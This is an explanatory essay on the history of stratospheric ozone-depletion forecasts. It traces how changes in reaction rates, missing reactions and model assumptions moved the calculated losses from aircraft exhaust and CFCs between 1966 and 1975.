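# Why forecasts of ozone depletion swung so widely in the 1970s and 1980s, and what the swings show about forecasting from theory

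## How ozone is made and destroyed, and how a forecast was calculated

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. From 1974, chemists tried to calculate how much of the layer would eventually be destroyed by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chlorine-containing gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. For the same assumed emissions, their estimates ranged from about 3 to 20 percent, depending on the year they did the calculation.

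All of these calculations used the same simple picture of how air moves. In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 international ozone assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues attributed the swings largely to changes in the chemistry, as laboratories revised old measurements and modelers added reactions they had overlooked.

### Chapman's four reactions

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, where ordinary oxygen has two. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2006), about 90 percent of it is in the stratosphere, which extends from an altitude of about 7 kilometers at the poles and 17 in the tropics up to about 50. Ozone heats this region by absorbing ultraviolet light, so the air gets warmer with height. Warm air above cold air does not tend to overturn, so gases mix up and down through the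 stratosphere slowly.

Most forecasts concern the ozone column, meaning all the ozone above a point on the ground. Scientists measure it in Dobson units. The global average is about 300 units, enough ozone to form a layer three millimeters thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C.

In 1930 the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman proposed that four reactions set this amount. The Berkeley chemist Harold Johnston, who took part in much of the later history, wrote them out in a retrospective paper, *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* (Johnston, 1981):

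1. O2 + sunlight (wavelengths below 242 nanometers) → O + O
2. O + O2 + M → O3 + M
3. O3 + sunlight → O2 + O
4. O + O3 → O2 + O2

M stands for any nearby molecule, usually nitrogen, that carries off energy that would otherwise break the new ozone molecule apart. Reaction 3 rarely causes a lasting loss of ozone, because the freed oxygen atom nearly always combines with an O2 to form ozone again by reaction 2. Chemists therefore count O and O3 together as "odd oxygen". Reaction 1 adds two units of odd oxygen and reaction 4 removes two, so in Chapman's scheme ozone builds up until the two reactions run at the same rate.

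Chapman's reactions alone leave far too much ozone. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a figure of about 790 Dobson units, while instruments measure 300 or so. Some other process must have the same result as reaction 4 but work faster.

### Catalytic cycles and reservoirs

That something is a catalytic cycle. It needs a radical, a fragment of a molecule with an unpaired electron, which makes it very reactive. In *Ozone Science*, a Canadian review, the cycle for a general radical X reads:

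- X + O3 → XO + O2
- O + XO → X + O2
- net: O + O3 → 2 O2

The net result is Chapman's reaction 4. X comes out unchanged and can react again, so one radical can remove a great many ozone molecules.

X can be nitric oxide (NO), hydroxyl (OH), chlorine (Cl) or bromine (Br), and the matching XO is NO2, HO2, ClO or BrO. Chemists call the first three pairs the NOx, HOx and ClOx families. In the lower stratosphere, where free oxygen atoms are scarce, hydroxyl also destroys ozone through a variant of the cycle in which HO2 reacts with a second ozone molecule instead of an oxygen atom, turning two ozone molecules into three of ordinary oxygen.

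Most of these radicals come from stable gases that rise intact from the ground. Ultraviolet light splits ozone and leaves some of the oxygen atoms energized. When one of these atoms hits nitrous oxide, a gas that soils release, it usually makes two molecules of NO; when it hits water vapor, it makes two hydroxyls. CFC-11 (CFCl3) and CFC-12 (CF2Cl2), the two main CFCs, are inert near the ground, but more energetic ultraviolet light higher up breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Supersonic aircraft would release nitrogen oxides directly into the stratosphere in their exhaust.

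Radicals do not stay free for long. Other reactions lock them into reservoir species, molecules that hold chlorine or nitrogen in a form that leaves ozone alone, and further reactions let them out again. Four of these matter throughout the history of the forecasts:

- Cl + CH4 → HCl + CH3 (methane locks chlorine into hydrochloric acid)
- OH + HCl → H2O + Cl (hydroxyl frees it)
- OH + NO2 + M → HNO3 + M (hydroxyl locks nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid)
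- ClO + NO2 + M → ClONO2 + M (the two families lock each other into chlorine nitrate)

According to *Twenty Questions* (2022), a later edition of the same guide, hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate are typically the most abundant of the reactive and reservoir gases that contain chlorine. Only the remainder destroys ozone, and a little algebra with the first two reactions shows how easily that remainder can change. If methane locks up chlorine as fast as hydroxyl frees it, then

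k₁ [Cl] [CH4] = k₂ [OH] [HCl], and so [Cl] / [HCl] = k₂ [OH] / (k₁ [CH4]),

where square brackets mean concentrations and k₁ and k₂ are the speeds of the two reactions. Doubling the hydroxyl doubles the ratio of free chlorine to hydrochloric acid, with no change in the total. The same extra hydroxyl pushes nitrogen the other way, out of NO2 and into nitric acid.

Fluorine and bromine differ greatly in how much of each stays in a form that destroys ozone. Hudson (1977), in *Chlorofluoromethanes and the Stratosphere*, a NASA workshop report, explains that fluorine from CFCs does little harm because its extremely reactive atoms quickly become hydrogen fluoride, which neither hydroxyl nor stratospheric sunlight breaks apart. Bromine mostly stays active as BrO, because it does not react with methane at any significant rate and its acid, hydrogen bromide, breaks apart easily. Johnston and colleagues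 rate bromine as much more destructive than chlorine, molecule for molecule. Even a forecaster who knew the total chlorine in the stratosphere exactly could be badly wrong about ozone without knowing how much of that chlorine was active.

### Rate coefficients

Each reaction in a model needs a number for its speed. When molecules A and B react on meeting, the rate is

rate = k [A] [B].

The constant k, called the rate coefficient, has units of cm³ per molecule per second when concentrations are in molecules per cubic centimeter and time is in seconds. It usually varies with temperature T, and chemists write this as k = A exp(−B/T), where A and B are now constants fitted to laboratory data. Reactions that involve a third body M also depend on pressure.

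Catalysis is powerful because a catalytic reaction can be much faster than Chapman's reaction 4. *A Summary of the LLNL One-Dimensional Transport-Kinetics Model of the Troposphere* (Wuebbles, 1981) lists the rates for one widely used model. Reaction 4 has k = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ exp(−2218/T), which makes it about nine times slower at 230 kelvin, a typical temperature 30 kilometers up, than in a warm laboratory. The reaction of oxygen atoms with NO2 has k = 9.3 × 10⁻¹² at any temperature. At 230 kelvin it is nearly ten thousand times faster than reaction 4, so one NO2 molecule for every ten thousand of ozone is enough to match Chapman's loss.

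To measure a rate constant, k, chemists produce a radical and track how quickly it reacts away. In a discharge-flow experiment, gas flows down a tube through an electrical discharge, which breaks some of it into radicals. A second gas, B, enters downstream in large excess, and a detector measures how much of the radical remains at different distances. Because the flow speed is known, each distance can be converted to a reaction time t. The radical decays as exp(−k[B]t), so the steepness of the decay gives k. Flash photolysis instead makes the radicals with a burst of light and follows their decay in real time. Both methods came into use in the 1950s and let chemists observe species such as atomic oxygen directly, where Chapman's followers had relied on indirect estimates.

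Radicals were still hard to measure. They disappear within a fraction of a second, both in the gas and on the walls of the tube. When two radicals react with each other, the experimenter has to know the amounts of both, while each is also reacting with itself. Hudson reported in 1977 that only two of the hydrogen-radical reactions might be known well enough to need no more study. For the rest, chemists typically had a fair value for the rate at room temperature and none at stratospheric temperatures. Measurements of three important reactions were inconsistent. Even for the nitrogen reactions, which were much better known, agreement between laboratories to within 25 to 40 percent was about the best that available methods could achieve.

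Pressure was another source of uncertainty. Three laboratories had used flow tubes to measure how fast chlorine nitrate forms, all at 6 torr or less, but the relevant pressure in the stratosphere was about 50 torr (sea-level pressure is 760). Modelers had to extrapolate the rate to the higher pressure using a theory of how molecules lose energy, and nobody had yet measured the reaction's products.

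Expert panels reviewed all this and published a recommended rate coefficient, k, for each reaction, with a reliability factor. A factor of 1.3 meant that the true k probably lay between the recommended value divided by 1.3 and that value multiplied by 1.3. Hudson's panel put the odds of this at about 5 to 3. The panel also refused to adjust any coefficient to make models agree better with the real stratosphere, so the forecasts were in this sense built up from laboratory chemistry.

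### One forecast, step by step

The longest run of forecasts came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Wuebbles described the laboratory's model as it stood in 1981. It was one-dimensional (1-D), meaning it treated the whole atmosphere as a single average column of air, from the ground to 56 kilometers. Models that also included differences between latitudes became widely used for these forecasts only later.

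The Livermore reaction list contained 141 reactions among 47 trace gases. Other groups used similar lists; *A Coupled Radiative-Convective-Photochemical Model of the Stratosphere* (Boughner and Nealy, 1979) used 115 reactions. Most of the Livermore coefficients came from the expert panels. Where no measurement existed, the modelers reasoned by analogy. For instance, they assumed that hypochlorous acid (HOCl) reacts with chlorine and hydroxyl much as hydrogen peroxide does.

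In 38 of the 141 reactions, sunlight splits a molecule. The speed of these reactions depends on how strongly the molecule absorbs each wavelength, how often absorption splits it, and how much light of that wavelength gets through the air above. The model divided the spectrum into 148 bands and recomputed the light at every height during the calculation, because losing ozone high up lets more ultraviolet through to the layers below.

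Night was harder to model, because following each sunrise and sunset for a century took too much computer time. Modelers used daily averages instead, but these can give the wrong reaction rate when two gases rise and fall together. Oxygen atoms exist only by day, and much of the ClO turns into chlorine nitrate at night, so the two react faster than modelers would calculate from their separate averages. In a test that Hudson reports, following the real daily cycle raised the rate of the ClO + O reaction at 30 kilometers by 60 percent, and the final ozone loss seemed likely to be about twice as large. Livermore first ran a version that followed day and night, then used it to calculate a correction factor for every reaction.

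**Vertical mixing.** A single column has no winds. Modelers assumed instead that each gas spreads from heights where it makes up a larger share of the air to heights where it makes up a smaller share, at a speed set by an eddy diffusion coefficient, K. For the concentration C of one gas at height z, in air of density ρ, this gives

∂C/∂t = ∂/∂z [ K ρ ∂(C/ρ)/∂z ] + P − L.

The left side is the change in the gas over time. The first term on the right is the gas that mixing brings in or carries away, P is chemical production, and L is chemical loss.

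No theory gave values for K, so modelers chose values that reproduced the measured profiles of methane and nitrous oxide and the spread of radioactive debris from nuclear bomb tests. The method was partly circular, because hydroxyl destroys methane and the amount of hydroxyl was calculated by the models. The bomb debris data left K uncertain by at least a factor of 2. This uncertainty mattered less for CFCs than for aircraft. Two rival K profiles gave the same eventual ozone loss from CFCs, because CFCs have to cross the whole lower stratosphere and only their average speed across it affects the result. Aircraft release their exhaust inside that region, so the details of the profile were critical for forecasting their effect.

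The model also needed boundary conditions, which specify what happens at its edges. A modeler could hold a gas at a fixed concentration at the ground or feed it in at a fixed rate. If nitrous oxide enters the air at a rate P and is removed at a rate s[A] by the surface and f[A] by the stratosphere, where [A] is its concentration, then [A] = P/(s + f) once supply and removal balance. A fixed concentration is right if the surface is the main sink, because [A] then hardly responds to events in the stratosphere, while a fixed rate of supply is right if the stratosphere is the main sink. Nobody knew the surface sinks of nitrous oxide well enough to choose. Johnston and colleagues found that the choice made almost no difference for small additions of chlorine but changed the ozone loss substantially for large ones.

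**Two runs and a subtraction.** With 44 gases calculated at 44 levels, the computer had to solve nearly 2,000 linked equations. The modeler ran them first without the pollutant and added up the ozone at all heights to get a baseline column. A second run included the pollutant, and the forecast was

100 × (column with pollutant − column without) / column without.

In 1985 the Livermore model calculated that the ozone column would shrink by 7.0 percent if CFC emissions stayed at their 1980 rate and temperatures stayed fixed. In the same run, ozone at 40 kilometers fell by 63 percent. The column changed much less because only a small part of it lies that high, and because ozone increased slightly at lower altitudes. Extra ultraviolet light reached those altitudes and made new ozone there, while ClO tied up some of the NO2 that would otherwise have destroyed ozone. Because the published percentage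 combined losses at some heights with gains at others, a change in the chemistry that affected either could alter it greatly.

Cicerone (1983) considered models of a single column of air useful despite their "obvious meteorological shortcomings". The case for them was that computers of the time could handle detailed chemistry or detailed winds, but not both, and the dispute over CFCs was mainly about chemistry.

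### Steady state and the standard perturbation

The 7 percent was a steady-state depletion, meaning the change in ozone after emissions have continued at a fixed rate until the atmosphere stops changing. In the Livermore model, a molecule of CFC-12 lasted 137 years on average, so an atmosphere that began with none of the gas would hold only about half of its final amount after a century. A steady-state figure is therefore not a forecast for a particular date. It is the calculated effect of one gas if its emissions stay constant, usually with everything else held as it is today. Johnston and colleagues compared such single-gas calculations to partial derivatives.

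Steady-state figures make it easy to compare one year's model with the next if the assumed emissions stay the same. Livermore fixed two imaginary cases and recalculated them about once a year from 1974. In the first, CFC-11 and CFC-12 were released forever at their 1974 production rates. In the second, 2,000 molecules of nitric oxide were added every second to each cubic centimeter of a layer one kilometer thick, centered at an altitude of 20 kilometers. The second case grew out of plans for a large fleet of supersonic aircraft, but Johnston stresses that it was not meant to match any actual fleet.

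These perturbations were standard, so when the calculated effect on ozone changed, the cause had to be in the model's coefficients, reaction list, mixing or boundary values. A forecast for the real world could also change because industry made more CFCs or an airline canceled its orders.

### Wrong numbers and missing reactions

A model of this kind can include every reaction and still be wrong because one of its numbers is wrong. In 1971 the atmospheric scientists Park and London calculated the effect of aircraft exhaust on ozone and mistakenly used a coefficient 10,000 times too large for a well-known reaction, 2 NO + O2 → 2 NO2. Sunlight splits NO2 and frees an oxygen atom, which then forms ozone, so the error made nitrogen oxides a strong source of ozone in the model, which they are not in the real stratosphere. Johnston found the error, and correcting the coefficient removed the false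 source. A bad measurement can cause the same kind of error. Doubt about the values of the numbers in a model is called parameter uncertainty.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a model contains the right processes at all. Peroxynitric acid, HO2NO2, is an example. It forms when HO2 combines with NO2, stores both, and can also destroy hydroxyl. Hudson noted in 1977 that no atmospheric model yet contained it. Better measurements of the reactions already included could not have made up for its absence.

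Leaving out a reaction amounts to setting its coefficient to zero with no error range. A modeler can vary every listed coefficient within its reliability factor and see how far the ozone forecast moves, but this doesn't show the effect of reactions missing from the list. Johnston and colleagues made the same distinction in 1985. They described uncertainty in the listed coefficients as open to quantitative analysis, and traced the other kind to a lack of data or to reactions left out "because no one has thought of them yet".

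Comparing a model with the real stratosphere could show that something was missing, but only crudely. *Assessment Models*, a companion chapter in the 1985 assessment, explains that a 1-D model cannot reproduce the weather on the day of a balloon flight, so a mismatch might come from the transport or from the chemistry. Scientists called agreement within a factor of two satisfactory for hydroxyl, on which much else depended, and the effect of a missing reaction could easily fall within that margin. Johnston and colleagues had possible reactions in mind, including some between reservoir species on droplets of sulfuric acid, but without laboratory rates they could neither add them to the models nor estimate how much difference they would make.

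## Up to 1975: the missing ozone sink and the first forecasts for supersonic aircraft

Johnston recounts that Chapman's four reactions still seemed to explain the amount of ozone around 1950, about twenty years after Chapman proposed them. This agreement relied on assumed and estimated inputs. To calculate how fast sunlight splits oxygen, Chapman and his successors needed the strength of the sun's far ultraviolet light, which the atmosphere absorbs before it reaches the ground. They assumed that the sun radiates like an ideal hot body at 6,000 kelvin, because that curve fits visible and near-ultraviolet light reasonably well. They had only indirect estimates for the speeds of reactions 2 and 4.

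In the 1950s, instruments carried above the stratosphere by rockets showed that the sun's far ultraviolet does not follow the 6,000-kelvin curve. Over the same years, direct laboratory measurements replaced the estimated rate coefficients. In 1966 the atmospheric scientist B. G. Hunt published a calculation in which Chapman's scheme gave too much ozone at every altitude and a column three to four times the real one. The earlier agreement had come from errors that offset each other by chance.

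The scheme also put ozone in the wrong places. Johnston (1971), in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, calculated the ozone column separately for each latitude from oxygen reactions alone. His result was about 640 Dobson units at 15 degrees from the equator, where weather stations measured about 250, and about 125 at 75 degrees, where they measured about 360. The calculation left out the winds that carry ozone from the tropics toward the poles, which explains the wrong pattern but not the excess ozone.

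### Hunt's two coefficients

Hunt offered an explanation for the excess in a second paper the same year. J. Hampson, at a Canadian defense laboratory, had suggested that radicals made from water vapor destroy ozone, and Hunt tested the idea with this cycle:

- OH + O3 → HO2 + O2
- HO2 + O3 → OH + 2 O2

Nobody had measured the speed of either reaction. Hunt found that the calculated ozone would agree with observations if the first had a rate coefficient of 5 × 10⁻¹³ cm³ per molecule per second and the second 1 × 10⁻¹⁴. With these values, water radicals would destroy about 80 percent of the ozone produced below 45 kilometers. This was the working model of the ozone layer from 1966 to 1971.

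The first forecast for supersonic aircraft was based on this account. Engines that burn hydrocarbon fuel emit water vapor, and several analyses around 1970 concluded that a large fleet would increase water vapor in the stratosphere by about 10 percent. H. Harrison of the Boeing laboratory calculated in 1970 that the added water would reduce the ozone column by 3.8 percent.

In 1971 the chemists Langley and McGrath, who had been studying how ultraviolet light breaks down ozone in moist air, reported that the coefficient for the OH + O3 reaction was below 1 × 10⁻¹⁶, at least 5,000 times smaller than Hunt needed. In Johnston's words, this "suddenly demolished Hunt's model", and it also removed the basis for Harrison's forecast. Experiments between 1973 and 1979 put both of Hunt's coefficients at about a tenth of what he had assumed, so Langley and McGrath's figure was itself too low by a factor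 of at least 500.

Hunt had chosen his model's coefficients so that it would reproduce the observed ozone column. The agreement was therefore poor evidence that water radicals were responsible for the ozone loss, since any other catalyst of the right strength would have lowered the column just as well. Identifying the right catalyst matters much more for a forecast than for a description of the present ozone layer, because the effect of a pollutant depends on which gases are already destroying ozone. If water radicals account for 80 percent of the loss, the water vapor in aircraft exhaust looks like the main danger and the nitrogen oxides seem minor. Much later, the Livermore model recalculated the effect of water vapor alone for a fleet burning as much fuel as the one planned in 1971. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991) gives the resulting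 loss as 0.09 percent, about a fortieth of Harrison's figure. Later rate panels avoided Hunt's mistake by never adjusting a coefficient to make a model fit the atmosphere.

The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen had already concluded in 1969 that Hunt's mechanism, though it matched the total amount of ozone, could not account for the ozone observed between 30 and 35 kilometers. He called the reaction of HO2 with ozone "very speculative" and left it out of his next calculation.

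### Crutzen's nitrogen cycle

That next calculation was Crutzen (1970), *The influence of nitrogen oxides on the atmospheric ozone content*. It proposed a different catalyst:

- NO + O3 → NO2 + O2
- NO2 + O → NO + O2

Crutzen took his concentrations of NO and NO2 from other researchers' estimates of how much the stratosphere gets from nitrous oxide, and most of his rate coefficients from published laboratory work. He then compared how much odd oxygen sunlight makes in a day over the equator with how much each family of reactions removes. At 35 kilometers, he found that sunlight made 270 billion units per cubic centimeter, while the nitrogen oxides removed 470 billion, the water radicals 45 billion, and Chapman's reaction 4 only 8 billion. Nitrogen oxides were the main cause of the loss from about 25 to 40 kilometers, and water radicals became more important near 50.

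The losses at 35 kilometers add up to almost twice the production. Crutzen did not adjust anything to close this gap. He pointed out that published measurements of the sunlight that splits oxygen differed by almost a factor of three, and that the amount of atomic oxygen was also uncertain. He claimed only that production and loss were of the same order of magnitude.

The weak point in Crutzen's work was the amount of NO and NO2, which nobody had measured in the stratosphere. His one indirect check was nitric acid, which forms from NO2 and which balloon instruments had detected there at about 3 parts per billion. He calculated how much nitric acid his amounts of NO and NO2 could produce and got a similar figure. But he had to assume a value for the unknown rate of formation, so the match was weak evidence. He urgently requested direct measurements.

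Observers supplied them over the following decade, and Crutzen's idea held up. Johnston (1980), in *Odd Nitrogen Processes*, explains how they could test it with very little modeling. Nearly all ozone destruction by nitrogen oxides has to pass through the slow step, NO2 + O, and each such reaction accounts for two ozone molecules. The loss rate is therefore

2 k [O] [NO2].

Several laboratories had measured k, and their results agreed to within about 10 percent. Instruments on the ground measured the NO2 overhead at many latitudes, and the concentration of oxygen atoms can be calculated from the observed ozone and sunlight. Over the whole globe, between 15 and 45 kilometers, nitrogen oxides destroyed 45 percent of the ozone that sunlight produced, and reactions among oxygen species alone destroyed 15 percent. A recalibration of the NO2 instruments soon raised the nitrogen oxide share to about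 60 percent.

Hunt and Crutzen had each filled a gap in the theory with values nobody had measured, Hunt for two rate coefficients and Crutzen for the abundance of a gas. It took measurements of those quantities to settle whether each scheme was right. The observed ozone column could not have settled it, because both schemes were built to account for that column.

### From "may be neglected" to half the ozone

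In 1970 the United States government was paying for two prototypes of a supersonic airliner, with a fleet of 500 or more to follow. Each aircraft would cruise in the stratosphere, at about 20 kilometers, for an average of seven hours a day. The political argument was mostly about cost and sonic booms. That summer a study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the exhaust would add between 7 and 70 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere, and concluded that such amounts "may be neglected" compared with the water vapor. Crutzen's paper, published the same year, implied that the stratosphere naturally contained only about 10 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides.

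A government advisory panel on the environmental effects of supersonic aircraft met in Boulder, Colorado, in March 1971. Nobody there mentioned Crutzen's proposal, according to Johnston and colleagues. Park and London presented a paper on water vapor and added nitrogen oxides as an afterthought. They assumed a natural nitrogen oxide level of 5 parts per billion and calculated that the ozone column would shrink by 1.8 percent in an extreme case where exhaust raised that level to 27. Johnston moved that the panel treat nitrogen oxides as potentially important in the stratosphere, but the panel voted the motion down.

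This calculation used the coefficient that was 10,000 times too large. Johnston repeated it with the right value and got a loss of 49 percent. His version also contained an error, because for the OH + O3 reaction he used Langley and McGrath's figure, which nobody yet knew was wrong.

He set out the fuller case that June. The core of it is a ratio that needs very little knowledge of the stratosphere. Without nitrogen oxides, odd oxygen disappears at the rate 2k₄[O][O3], where k₄ is the coefficient of Chapman's reaction 4. Nitrogen oxides add 2k[O][NO2]. Dividing the new total by the old one gives

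ρ = 1 + k[NO2] / (k₄[O3]),

and the concentration of oxygen atoms, which is hard to know, cancels out. With the coefficients Johnston used for 220 kelvin, k is about 4,600 times k₄, so one molecule of NO2 for every 4,600 of ozone doubles the rate of loss.

Most oxygen atoms in the stratosphere come from ozone that sunlight has split, so [O] rises and falls with [O3], and the total loss is proportional to ρ[O3]². If production stays the same, ozone settles at a level proportional to 1/√ρ. Doubling the loss rate therefore leaves 71 percent of the ozone, and removing half takes a fourfold increase. Even so, not much exhaust was needed. All the ozone in the atmosphere weighs about 3.2 billion tonnes, and one part in 4,600 of that is roughly 700,000 tonnes. By Johnston's estimate, 500 aircraft would emit that much nitrogen dioxide in about five months, and gases at their cruising height stay in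 the stratosphere for around two years.

### Where the exhaust ends up

These sums treat the nitrogen oxides as evenly mixed with the ozone, which exhaust released at 20 kilometers would not be. In 1971 nobody could calculate how it would spread upward and downward. Johnston instead took a fixed quantity, two years' worth of exhaust distributed evenly around the globe, and tried it in six layers of different thickness. He then repeated the exercise with ten times as much, to represent the air near busy flight routes. The natural background was one that reproduced the observed ozone column well. The losses in the ozone column, in percent, were:

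| Layer holding the exhaust (km) | Global average amount | Ten times that amount |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 | 3 | 3 |
| 19–23 | 12 | 14 |
| 18–25 | 19 | 28 |
| 17–27 | 23 | 42 |
| 16–29 | 21 | 48 |
| 15–31 | 20 | 50 |

A tenfold increase in exhaust makes no visible difference in the thinnest layer, because the exhaust can destroy only the ozone within that single kilometer. The same exhaust reaches more ozone when it is spread over a thicker layer. In the right-hand column, the forecast ozone loss ranges from 3 to 50 percent, although the chemistry, natural background and mass of pollutant are the same throughout. Johnston considered all these distributions reasonable, given what meteorologists then knew about air motions.

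From the smaller amount, Johnston estimated that global ozone would change by −13 ± 10 percent, a figure he and his colleagues record along with his reasoning. He borrowed an idea from statistical mechanics, the physics of systems too complicated to follow in detail, and treated the possible cases as equally likely where he lacked information. The error bar is the spread of results in the left-hand column, from 3 to 23 percent. It reflects only uncertainty about the thickness of the layer and does not account for errors in the rate coefficients or for reactions he left out.

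Johnston had also been careful in estimating emissions. The engine manufacturer's figure was 42 grams of nitric oxide per kilogram of fuel, but he cut it to about a third because ordinary jets of the day emitted much less. His main conclusion was still that nitrogen oxides at the expected concentrations would reduce the ozone shield by about a factor of two. He added that the damage would be smaller if NO2 turned into nitric acid faster than the poorly known rates suggested, and he advised chemists to look for unexpected reactions.

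He was more confident that the details of air motion could not save the ozone layer. He had calculated ρ for 60 combinations of temperature, nitric oxide and atomic oxygen, meant to span the whole daytime stratosphere. Nitrogen oxides sped up ozone loss by more than 10 percent in 57 of them and slowed it in none. He therefore argued that winds would only move the exhaust from one place where it did harm to another. The argument would have been sound if his list of reactions had been complete, but the missing chemistry undermined it.

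Three years later Johnston himself, with his co-worker E. Quitevis, showed that it was not. In city smog, nitrogen oxides make ozone. They do so with the help of fuel gases such as methane, whose breakdown by hydroxyl produces HO2:

- HO2 + NO → OH + NO2
- NO2 + sunlight → NO + O
- O + O2 + M → O3 + M

Methane is present in the stratosphere too. Johnston and Quitevis calculated that below about 13 kilometers, these reactions make ozone faster than the nitrogen cycle destroys it. Exhaust from an aircraft at 20 kilometers spreads up and down, so some of it destroys ozone above that level and some makes ozone below it. If aircraft cruised low enough, total ozone would increase. The predicted effect now depended heavily on where the winds carried the exhaust.

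### The Climatic Impact Assessment Program

In the fall of 1971 Congress assigned the Department of Transportation a research effort on the effects of supersonic aircraft, called the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, to be finished by the end of 1974. The program paid for measurements of nitrous oxide, nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide and nitric acid in the stratosphere, many of them the first made. It also supported laboratory work on reaction rates and the first serious models in which chemistry and transport changed together over time. The effort to build a common set of rate coefficients for atmospheric models also dates from 1971, and the review *Towards a quantitative understanding of atmospheric ozone* (1989) traces it to the scare over aircraft exhaust.

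One of the program's models, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined three-dimensional winds with chemistry that varied by height and latitude. It calculated that releasing 1.8 million tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year in a corridor ten degrees wide in the Northern Hemisphere would reduce ozone by an average of 12 percent worldwide and 25 percent near the North Pole. Johnston's 1971 estimate assumed the same emissions, and the model's global loss was almost exactly at the middle of his range. The model replaced his guesses about where the exhaust would go, but both calculations depended on what chemists in the early 1970s knew about the reactions, so their agreement could not rule out a reaction missing from both. The program concluded that nitrogen oxides from supersonic aircraft reduce ozone and recommended redesigning engines to emit one-sixtieth as much.

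The Livermore results show how much the chemistry alone could change a forecast. For the standard injection of nitric oxide at 20 kilometers, the laboratory's model gave an ozone loss of 33 percent in 1972 and 10 percent when the program ended in 1975. The modelers kept the same description of air motion throughout, so Johnston attributes the changes to the treatment of sunlight, the choice of gases, and the rate coefficients. From 1971 to 1977, most models put the loss from a large fleet between 5 and 20 percent.

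According to Johnston, new or revised factors of some importance turned up about every six months, and a major one every couple of years, so a calculation could be out of date before a journal had printed it. Measurements of the atmosphere stayed useful much longer. He could still use the nitric acid profiles of 1970 to check the newest models a decade later, when nobody would cite a 1970 model's ozone profile as evidence.

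The deadline made matters worse. One reaction that removes hydrogen radicals from the stratosphere is

OH + HO2 → H2O + O2.

In 1974, experiments at high temperature put its coefficient at 1 to 2 × 10⁻¹¹, while two separate studies at low temperature gave 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reviewers Hampson and Garvin found no reason to prefer either result. They listed 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ as equally valid and recommended that modelers run their calculations with both values.

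Everyone was busy finishing the report for Congress, and according to Johnston nobody acted on the advice until the program was over. Modelers had been using the higher value. When they tried the lower one, their models removed less hydroxyl and converted more nitrogen dioxide to nitric acid, so the calculated damage from aircraft shrank. This was an early step toward the forecasts of the late 1970s, in which the same exhaust slightly increased the ozone column.

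## 1974 to 1976: the CFC forecast and the discovery that chlorine nitrate mattered

Chemists knew that chlorine could destroy ozone before anyone worried about CFCs. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone worked out the catalytic cycle in 1973, while considering hydrogen chloride from volcanoes and the planned space shuttle's rockets. The cycle seemed unimportant at first because nobody had detected chlorine in the stratosphere or found a natural source that could supply much of it (Hoffmann and Klauder, *Fluorocarbons*, an environmental impact statement that the US Food and Drug Administration completed in 1978).

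In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs were an artificial source of chlorine in the stratosphere. The British scientist James Lovelock had found CFC-11 in every air sample he tested on a voyage from England to Antarctica, in amounts suggesting that roughly all the gas ever made was still in the air. Rowland (1995) recalled in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that he and Molina had set out to learn where it would eventually go, and that neither had much experience with atmospheric chemistry.

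### From spray can to ozone loss

Their argument began with the claim that nothing destroys CFCs near the ground. Most gases released there break up in visible light, dissolve in rain or react with hydroxyl. CFCs do not absorb the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere, barely dissolve in water, and have no hydrogen atoms for hydroxyl to remove. Laboratory measurements and Lovelock's inventory supported this claim. By comparing the amount in the air with industrial production, Molina and Rowland could already say that CFC-11 lasts more than 10 years and CFC-12 more than 30. They could not rule out a slow removal process that nobody had thought of.

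The second link was that ultraviolet light splits CFCs in the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland had measured in the laboratory how strongly CFCs absorb some of the relevant wavelengths, but they had to calculate how much of this light reaches each altitude. Their figure for 30 kilometers could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Their splitting rates imply that a CFC-11 molecule held at 30 kilometers would survive for about 40 days and a CFC-12 molecule for about a year. At 20 kilometers, with more ozone and oxygen overhead, both would last about a hundred times longer.

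Few CFC molecules are that high at any one time, so their average lifetime depends mainly on how fast air carries them up. Molina and Rowland tried several mixing speeds in a one-dimensional model and got lifetimes of 40 to 150 years. If emissions stayed constant, the amount of CFCs in the air would reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time.

When Molina and Rowland published their CFC forecast in 1974, nobody had measured any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons carrying empty containers that opened at chosen heights. Rowland reported that the amounts of CFC-11 they collected agreed very well with those calculated for each height. This was strong evidence that CFCs reach the stratosphere and break up where the theory predicted, but the measurements did not test what the freed chlorine did next.

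Molina and Rowland used laboratory rate coefficients to calculate the chlorine's effect on ozone. ClO reacts with oxygen atoms about six times faster than NO2 does, so chlorine is the stronger catalyst. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone at least a thousand times for each time it reacts with methane to form hydrochloric acid. The amount of active chlorine also depends on the amount of hydroxyl, which they said was known "only roughly". This last step in their argument was a calculation, and nobody had yet detected Cl or ClO in the stratosphere to check it.

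The 1974 paper compared the chlorine from CFCs with sources of nitric oxide, which also destroys ozone, but did not forecast a percentage loss of ozone. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimeter of the earth's surface. The natural supply of nitric oxide, measured the same way, was 25 to 150 million molecules, and other researchers had calculated that aircraft adding 50 million would reduce the ozone column by 6 percent. Molina and Rowland also warned that they had considered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about chlorine reactions on particles.

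### The first percentages

In September 1974 Cicerone, Stolarski and Stacy Walters calculated in *Stratospheric Ozone Destruction by Man-Made Chlorofluoromethanes* that, at current levels of use, chlorine would be destroying ozone faster than all natural processes by 1985 or 1990. The first published estimates of the eventual ozone loss were about 7 to 13 percent if emissions continued at the rates of the early 1970s. Livermore's 1975 model gave a steady-state loss of 14 percent for the laboratory's standard case, which was based on 1974 production.

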